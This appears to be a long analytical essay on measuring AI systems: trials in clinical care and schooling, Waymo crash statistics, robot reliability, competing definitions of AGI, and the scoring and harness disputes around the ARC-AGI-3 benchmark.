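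The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is defensible, but it omits that the trial's main outcome showed no significant difference. Michigan Public (2026) reports on an officer who says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the tool. That case shows how AI can help, but the trial is needed to measure how often it does.

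Penda may still have good reasons to keep AI Consult. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, though these figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the size of the trial. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) describes a trial in which users of a therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. This is good news for people who would otherwise be waiting for care, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot is as good as a therapist or how much of the benefit came from simply getting attention.

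### How many cases it takes to show that harm is rare

AMIE's 100 conversations without a safety stop sound reassuring, but there is a simple way to calculate how much they prove. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of n cases in a row without harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For AMIE, n is 100, so the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The bound applies only to patients like those in the study, which excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems.

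Suppose that doctors cause serious harm in one of every 10,000 consultations of a certain kind. An AI system would have to complete 30,000 such consultations without serious harm before anyone could say with 95% confidence that it was safer than doctors.

Even a system that caused harm half as often as doctors, once in 20,000 consultations, would probably fail that test, because it would have only a 22% chance of causing no harm in 30,000 consultations. If the test allowed a few harms, researchers would need about 200,000 consultations for an 80% chance of showing that the system was safer. If they also had to measure the doctors' rate in a control group, they would need about 470,000 consultations in each group. Agweyu and colleagues similarly conclude that their own trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

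These calculations assume that somebody notices every harm, which takes follow-up, and that the system stays the same. GPT-4o was already out of date when the Penda results appeared, and developers have some reason to say that trials can't keep pace with their models. But officers may still leave a new model's alerts unread, and patients may still describe their symptoms incompletely, so a trial's findings about users should stay relevant for longer than its estimate of the model's accuracy. For rare harms, the practical answer is to keep counting after launch and to begin with uses where a clinician still makes the decision.

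### Teaching

Harm in teaching is harder to see because the pupil may be getting everything right. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomised trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. During four 90-minute maths sessions, some pupils practised with their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers helped prepare the hint version, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

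KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with only their books, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it. Those with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems than the books-only group, but did no better or worse on the test. The practice scores measured the pupil and the chatbot together. A school that judged the software by those scores would have chosen the hint version expecting a benefit it didn't have, and might well have bought the harmful ordinary chatbot too.

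Several other trials found gains:

| Trial | How pupils met the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1,763 pupils | Teachers used it in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 standard deviations in maths |
| Nigeria, six weeks | Teachers guided extra after-school English sessions | +0.23 standard deviations in English |
| United States, 1,800 pupils | It advised their 900 human tutors | 4 points more likely to master a topic |
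| Britain, 165 pupils | A human tutor checked and could revise every message | 66.2% solved problems on new topics, against 60.7% with human tutors alone |

The Sierra Leone figures come from *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The evidence for this gain (p = 0.029) is weaker than it would be with 1,763 independent pupils, because pupils in the same class share a teacher and there were only 48 classes. All 12 schools were in one district (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*).

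De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues ran the Nigerian trial for the World Bank and reported it in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025). The control group had no after-school sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching. The American trial tested Tutor CoPilot, a system that suggests what a tutor could say next. Pupils of the lower-rated tutors gained most, about nine points. Tutors using the system asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

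The British trial's result is the least certain. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, calls the trial exploratory. Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* presents the 5.5-point gain as a main finding, but a commenter on Eedi's newsletter noted that the interval around it runs from −1.5 to +12.4. There is about a 94% chance that the effect is positive, but it could be negligible. Eedi's *Launched* announces a 12-week follow-up with 1,525 pupils, which should give a much clearer answer.

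The harm occurred where pupils could ask the chatbot for the answer without anyone intervening. Making the chatbot give hints instead removed the harm but produced no gain. In the trials that found gains, a teacher or tutor ran the session. The adult plausibly made the difference, but the trials also used different models, subjects and comparison groups. A trial that gave the same tutor program to classes with and without a teacher's guidance would settle the question.

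Involving an adult does not guarantee good results either. FutureEd describes a randomised study, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", of 193 Turkish teachers and their pupils. One of the researchers, Sungu, thinks the teachers may have used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the quality suffered.

Schools can avoid the worst mistake by testing pupils without the AI, and doing so again later. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) uses this design with undergraduates, who take unaided tests immediately after learning about a topic and again a week later.

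### Driving, and robots in unfamiliar places

Driverless taxis provide the best model for evidence about physical work. Waymo's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025) compares the crashes of driverless cars over that distance with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The AGI Society lists the comparison among the established benchmarks for abilities outside text.

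This analysis compares injuries per mile driven with a proper human baseline, and does so at scale. It measures actual injuries rather than how well the software recognises a cyclist in a test image, and counting them per mile makes large and small fleets comparable. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the result applies only to the places and conditions in which its cars drive.

Even 56.7 million miles is too few to show whether a self-driving fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.25 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than that. No deaths in 56.7 million miles would still be compatible with a rate as high as 5.3 per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so they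 can reveal a difference sooner.

Waymo's software is specialised for driving. Its record shows that an AI system can do dangerous physical work more safely than people after years of testing on that one job, but it gives little evidence of whether a general model can do other physical tasks, such as unloading a dishwasher.

Other robots run on general models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into a series of movements. Because such a model has learned from text and pictures as well as from robots, it may cope with an object that no robot has handled before. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 succeeded in 62% of attempts in unfamiliar scenarios, compared with 32% for its predecessor. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, the kind of setting that makes the coffee test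 hard. Both results are too old to show what the best robots can do now.

A robot's success rate means little without the setting. Suppose a robot handles 99% of objects correctly. In a warehouse where it picks 600 items an hour, it will fail six times an hour, and if each failure takes a minute to fix, one worker can look after ten robots. In a home where it washes 30 dishes a day, it will drop about two a week, and few families would put up with that. A buyer should also ask whether the objects and rooms were new to the robot, whether a person controlled it remotely when it got stuck, and what it broke when it failed.

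Evidence as good as Waymo's would compare a household robot's injuries and breakages per hour of work with those of people doing the same chores. To show that the robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, its maker would need three million hours without such an injury. It would take 1,000 robots, each working three hours a day, 1,000 days to reach that total.

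## Choosing a standard for general competence

A record of injuries per hour can show whether a robot is safe enough for a home kitchen, but not whether it is generally competent. Judging the general competence of a robot or any other AI system requires a standard, and somebody has to decide which abilities the standard covers, how good the system has to be at them, and whom to compare it with.

Researchers and companies define AGI so differently that a system can pass one standard and fail another on the same evidence. Small differences in wording can also change forecasts. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites a survey in which experts gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Those forecasts are now dated, but a 69-year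 gap between two such similar events is a reason to be wary of any forecast about "AGI" that doesn't define the term. People who think AGI is impossible also need a definition, because *Pathways to AGI* (2026) is right that denying the possibility already assumes one.

### Success in every possible environment

The most ambitious standard is a formula. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they condensed the common idea into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as:

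Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every computable environment μ

The agent is π, and μ is an environment, which is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

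Nobody can compute this score. To be sure of K(μ), you would have to know whether any shorter program produces the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

Researchers can estimate the score by sampling simple environments, but the score still depends on the choice of programming language, because that determines the length of the shortest program. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess takes very few bits, so good chess players get high scores. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this choice makes the measure entirely subjective. The formula is therefore more useful as an account of what generality means than as a test, though it has the rare advantage of not depending on what humans are good at.

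### Doing paid work

OpenAI's charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This standard is appealing because AGI's effect on work is a large part of why people care whether it has arrived.

Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a mental ability. A system can replace a worker because it is cheap, even if it doesn't match the worker's thinking, and it can match human thinking in areas where nobody gets paid. The charter also doesn't specify which workers the system must beat, how much supervision it may have, or whether it qualifies if it could do the work but employers haven't adopted it.

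A standard based on economically valuable work also shifts when prices change. If AI makes drafting contracts almost free, that task stops being a large share of such work, and the system has to master other tasks to meet the standard. Some forecasters avoid this by fixing a year. Their threshold is the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers actually automate them.

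Competence in a single occupation doesn't meet any of these versions. *Pathways to AGI* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, and that she notes Claude's coding is comparable to that of the company's top engineers. That is impressive, but "most work" includes many jobs other than coding.

### Learning something new

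François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests should measure how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, rather than how skilled it is. His standard accounts for what the system already knew and how much practice it had.

Suppose two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the faster learner far more intelligent. The distinction matters because a developer with enough data and computing power can train a system to do almost any fixed task well, and that skill may be no evidence of how well the system would handle another task.

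This standard is hard to turn into a test. The puzzles may measure only a talent for one kind of puzzle. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 covers only fluid intelligence and the ability to adapt efficiently, and he doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI. It is also hard to measure how much practice a model has had, because it has read much of the internet and nobody knows how many similar puzzles it has effectively seen.

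### Comparing a system with people

The remaining standards compare the system with people across a broad set of mental tasks. *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines the grid that gave AlphaFold the top rating for narrow systems. A general system is "Emerging" if it does as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better, at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults at most of them, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone.

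Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the Emerging level. The Competent level best fits what most people had meant by AGI. Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system can be very capable while people still direct everything it does. The framework's weakness is that it describes a good set of tests without supplying one, so two examiners who chose different tasks could put the same system at different levels.

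Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI more specifically, as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of its mental abilities. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by finding which abilities tend to go together in people. An AI can earn up to 10 percentage points in each of ten domains, and a total of 100% means AGI.

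| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

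These scores are historical. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and models have clearly improved since GPT-5. On a separate index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5. The 57% figure is therefore out of date as a measure of AI today, and the index can't be used to estimate a new one because there is no way to convert between the two scales.

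The list deliberately leaves out physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with an earlier list of 16 abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew and finds that six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, are missing. That is reasonable for a test of the mind, but a system could score 100% and still be unable to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

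A more serious doubt is whether tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards probably has a good working memory, which also helps with mental arithmetic and following an argument, but a three-line program can reverse a million digits and do nothing else. Psychologists know what a test score predicts about a person because they have checked it on many people. The same score may not predict the same things about a language model.

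### Ten faculties and a human sample

Burnell and colleagues address part of this problem by testing people and machines side by side. Eight of the ten faculties they identify are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require combinations of these.

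Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that it can't have seen the answers, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system beats, and show the ten results as a profile with margins of error.

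The margins matter because the same system can give very different answers to the same question. Tasks should also vary in format, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions even if it is bad at the skill they are meant to test.

The main objection is that most of this doesn't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and the profiles in their paper describe three imaginary systems. They are working with academics on new tests.

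The paper describes a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but very few people are above the median at everything. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in 11 people in the sample would meet the standard. It is therefore a higher bar than "as good as the average person", though it may be a fair demand to make of a machine that companies sell for every purpose, since people specialise and can ask each other for help.

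### How the scores are combined

Evaluators have to combine a profile of ten scores to reach a verdict, and the method they choose can determine the result. Suppose a system scores 90 in nine abilities and 10 in the other. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 82. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is about 72. Its harmonic mean, ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/10), or 50.

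Now compare it with a more even system that scores 75 in everything:

| Method | Nine scores of 90 and one of 10 | Ten scores of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | 72 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 75 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 75 |

The uneven system beats the other on the ordinary average but loses to it under every other method, because the methods differ in how much they let a strength make up for a weakness.

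Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average that Hendrycks and colleagues use for exactly this reason. Human abilities depend on each other, he argues, and no amount of general knowledge makes up for being unable to remember anything new. His measure starts from a family of averages:

AGI_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to s₁₀, and p works as θ did in Jones's model of research. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean. Fourati averages the result over every p from −1 to 1, which equals the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. The uneven system in the table gets about 70.

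On this measure GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (the figure in an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper) to 24%. Fourati points out that 24% is closer to GPT-5's results on a hard ARC-AGI test. But there are many benchmarks to choose from, so a match with one of them is weak evidence.

Fourati's numbers also depend heavily on how he treats a zero. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces it with one millionth of full marks. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's score would have been about 36% rather than 24%. That difference is hard to justify, because a system with 1% of an adult's ability to store memories is barely more useful than one with none. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% would lift the ordinary average by three points, but it would lift Fourati's measure from 24% to about 55%.

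The way the domains are divided matters just as much. McGrew's earlier list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, although later versions of the theory separate them. If we merge the two domains and average their scores, GPT-5's ordinary average rises from 57% to 61% with no change in its abilities. Its geometric mean, which would be zero with a true zero in the list, rises to 54%.

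The right average depends on what the system will be used for. If its tasks mostly need one ability at a time, a weakness affects only some of them, and the ordinary average is a fair summary. If nearly every task needs memory, a system without it will fail at nearly everything, and the lowest score is more informative. The methods agree on a perfect score, because a system can average 100% only by scoring 100% in every domain. The choice of method therefore doesn't affect whether a system meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but it does affect a claim that some system is "57% of the way there."

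### The argument that AGI is undefinable

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) makes the more basic objection that "this system is AGI" has no meaning until somebody specifies a family of tasks, how often each comes up, a scoring rule, and a budget of computing power, time and tools. The paper then lists nine conditions that a system has to meet relative to those choices. The simplest, breadth, requires a certain score on all but a small share of tasks.

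Majumdar's central result is that a system can meet the conditions for one mix of tasks and fail them for another. An assistant that is excellent in English and useless in Swahili will pass or fail depending on which language its users speak. He also cites a well-known theorem that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible task, so a method that does better than average on some tasks must do worse than average on others.

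This is correct, and it is a good reason to ignore any claim of AGI that comes without a standard, but it doesn't show that a standard is impossible. A car's fuel consumption depends on the road, the speed and the load, so regulators compare cars under fixed test conditions. The theorem about learning also gives as much weight to tasks with no pattern as to any others, though no person can learn those tasks either and hardly anyone needs them done.

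Majumdar's stronger conclusions are less convincing. He states that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a passing system fail, but his theorem assumes a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 3%. To make the system fail the definition, added tasks that it always fails would have to make up about 2% of the new mix. Only a system already close to the limit is as fragile as he suggests. The proof of a similar theorem, about small changes to the tasks themselves, works only if the definition allows no failures.

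He also argues that nobody can certify AGI. Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, shows that no program can read any other program's code and always correctly determine whether that program behaves in a given way. So no procedure can sort all possible systems into AGI and non-AGI from their code, and no system can determine whether it is AGI itself.

An examiner has the easier job of judging one system by testing it and accepting a small chance of error. If the system completes 60 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it fails on less than 5% of tasks chosen the same way. Borderline systems will still be hard to classify, as borderline students are.

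One of the nine conditions also shows how easily a formal definition can go wrong. Majumdar requires that access to tools improve the system's results by some minimum amount, so a system that did everything perfectly without tools would not count as AGI.

### When a definition can settle a claim

If a standard is possible but many are available, we need a way to compare them. Aguilera Briones asks whether a definition would let independent judges agree on a verdict, and gives five criteria:

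- Clear test: competent people could run it and get the same result.
- Breadth: the definition fixes a wide range of abilities in advance, or requires success at tasks the system wasn't prepared for.
- Autonomy: it specifies whether the system must act on its own. Either answer will do.
- Comparison group: it specifies which people, or what other standard, the system has to match.
- Stability: nobody can change the threshold after seeing the results, and old scores remain comparable with new ones.

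| Standard | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison group | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

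The top row is the informal standard behind many announcements. Aguilera Briones tests it on a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as the comparison, but they require a match in all ten domains, while the claim relies on whichever tasks the speaker has picked. Based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim was true only by the informal standard. Someone could reply that the other standards are too strict for a system that already does most of an educated adult's job, which is a fair argument for choosing a different standard if it is made openly.

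One author assigned the ratings, and nobody has yet checked whether other judges would agree. The "high" rating for the clarity of the Hendrycks test seems generous, because people can assess the tasks by hand and may mark them differently. The table also omits two of the standards above. Legg and Hutter's formula would rate poorly on having a clear test, since nobody can compute it. The standard from Burnell and colleagues would rate well on breadth and the comparison group, but would only partly meet the test criterion until they finish building their test.

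Aguilera Briones adds a sixth, unrated check. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who declares that a system has passed, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. An author with a stake in the verdict can still write a good definition, but people outside a company have more reason to accept a verdict that the company didn't issue about itself.

### Which standard to use

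For questions about jobs, the charter's approach comes closest to what is needed, but it lacks a fixed year, a list of occupations, and limits on cost and supervision. An employer deciding about a particular task doesn't need a standard for AGI and can use the break-even calculation instead. Scores for mental abilities are a poor substitute, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their own scores don't directly predict automation.

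Safety rules should apply before a system becomes general. A system that scored 90 at attacking computer networks and 10 at nine other abilities would average only 18, but it could still do enormous damage. Rules therefore work better with a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety policies. These thresholds can be cautious, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. The Levels framework helps by grading autonomy separately, since a capable system that acts alone needs different rules from one that only answers questions. Regulators also need to know a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, which Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave out of their ten faculties.

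For science, a full profile is best. Burnell and colleagues' design compares AI with people better, but researchers can already use the Hendrycks test. Chollet's standard also measures how fast a system learns, which a single set of scores can miss. Researchers who want one number should publish the ten scores behind it and say how they combined them.

A contract that refers to "AGI" needs a clear test, a named judge and rules that neither side can change alone, and even then the term is risky. Under the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft that began in 2019, OpenAI reportedly had the power to determine when it had reached AGI, which affected Microsoft's rights to its technology. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such announcement. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and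 the remaining payments independent of any technological milestone. Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents contain no explanation for this. Two companies with strong incentives to make the definition work changed its role twice in seven years, so anyone drafting a similar contract could save trouble by using a date or a revenue figure instead.

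## Testing a system for general competence

Even with a good definition of AGI, a badly run test can give the wrong verdict. The tasks may have leaked, the developer may have published the best of a dozen runs, or the system may have had a week for work that people had to finish in an hour. A tester can prevent most of these problems in seven steps:

1. Choose the standard, the passing score and the way of combining scores before seeing any results.
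2. Keep the tasks private, and make them unlike anything already published.
3. Give the same tasks to a described group of people under the same conditions.
4. State the harness and the budget, including money, time and number of attempts.
5. Run the test several times and publish every run.
6. Report the weakest abilities next to the average.
7. Let outsiders with no stake in the result check it.

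ARC-AGI-3 is a good benchmark to try these steps on. Its makers have published a lot about how they built it, and AI went from almost complete failure to a perfect score on it in under eight months.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, released the benchmark in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). It consists of 135 small video games. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, and a model is told in its prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

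In the game cd82, for example, the player recreates a pattern shown at the top left of the screen by turning a bucket the right way and dipping it in paint. A new player has to find out what each key does, work out that the aim is to copy the pattern, and plan the moves. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. The designers relied only on ideas that small children have, such as objects persisting and bumping into each other. They ruled out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

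The score depends on how many actions a system takes, because a player that tries everything will eventually win without having understood much. For each level:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a limit of 115%

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. Thinking and taking notes don't count as actions. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops the run at about that point. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the game's score and the first a fifteenth. The final score is the average over all the games, with a maximum of 100%.

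Very different performances can earn the same score. A system would get 62.7% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched people on 62.7% of the games and made no progress in the rest. Leading models are closer to the second pattern. Once they understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

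### How well people do

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, 486 of them according to its paper and 458 according to a later release of the data. Each person came for 90 minutes, received $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved, and tried about nine games. Like the models, they had never seen the games before and got no explanation of them. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them had completed.

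That is the basis for the claim that people can solve 100% of the games. The claim is true of people collectively, but a typical tester did much worse. The figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck.

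momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, calls the contrast between people's 100% and AI's 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce it. The criticism of the 100% is fair. A system that scores 100% has done far better than a typical tester, because it has finished every game. But the scoring rule can't explain much of the gap in spring 2026, when people completed four in ten attempts and the models hardly got past the opening levels.

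The 42% may also understate what people can do. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, though people had at least 20. Participants had 90 minutes in total and earned a bonus for each game they solved, so they had a good reason to abandon hard ones. A longer session with fewer games would measure their ability better.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best score by a leading model when ARC-AGI-3 launched was 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains some of the failures. Within six actions of starting the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the bucket and which dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan. In another game, it won the first level despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character, then failed the second level, which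 required the real rule. Because a model can win a level with a wrong account of the rules, there is good reason to read the record of a run as well as its score.

Scores rose quickly from July, using two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model keeps any notes it writes but loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The other harness, the "provider adapter", uses the company's own features to keep that reasoning and to summarise conversations when they no longer fit in the model's memory.

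| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

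The table lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon as adapter scores, which is an inference. ARC Prize's *Results* gives both scores without naming the harness, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows either the adapter or the standard harness. But Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the highest score with the standard harness is Fable 5.2's 81.2%, so both scores almost certainly come from the adapter.

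The most widely shared comparison in September put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement in two months.

The 99.9% is also the best of six scores, which ARC Prize got by running Astra with the adapter at six levels of reasoning effort. The lowest was 96.7%. Astra scored highest at the "high" setting and got 98.6% at the maximum setting. According to TNW, OpenAI reported 98.6% in its draft announcement and 99.99% in the published version. The difference hardly matters here, but choosing the setting after seeing the scores could matter a great deal for a model close to a passing score.

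ARC Prize runs each setting only once. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort. Repeat runs would show whether this odd result was chance. Scores are also uncertain because companies' models play only 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. If a model either solved each game or failed it completely, a score of 62.7% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way as an estimate of how it would do on other games of the same kind.

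### Does the harness belong to the system?

In July OpenAI argued that the standard harness understated its models' abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82 when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old material. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a standard setup, without any provider's special settings, keeps the comparison fair.

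OpenAI has a good point that human players don't forget every unwritten thought after each move, so a harness that erases a model's unwritten reasoning after each move tests it under worse conditions. Any developer can also switch on retained reasoning, and it helps with work outside games. It made Astra cheaper to run too, with the 99.9% run costing about $18,800 and the 62.7% run about $26,100.

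ARC Prize's strongest argument is that a harness can contain the intelligence of the people who built it. To demonstrate this, it made a "Human Intelligence Harness" with as much human knowledge of the public games as possible, which scored 95.3% according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. In an earlier experiment, researchers built a harness around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but left it at 0% on another. Its success depended on whether its builders' strategy happened to suit the game.

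Other outside harnesses have produced dramatic gains:

- NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with an agent system called AVO.
- Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to score 99% on the public games. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it.

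Schema's method of testing ideas against observations could be useful well beyond games, but there are reasons for some caution about its score. If Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran the game again with Fable 5 and kept the better result. The games were also public. *Schema* (2026) explains that ARC Prize does not release the private ones for general academic use.

A harness counts as part of the system if the system also uses it, unchanged, for the other tasks in the assessment. A general memory feature therefore qualifies, but a collection of tips for one benchmark does not. If a company uses one harness for puzzles, another for programming and a third for office work, it has tested three systems. The provider adapter counts as long as OpenAI uses it for all the tasks, and 99.9% is then the better estimate of what Astra can do. The standard harness is still better for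 comparing models, and it also measures how well a model selects what to write down, which matters in long jobs.

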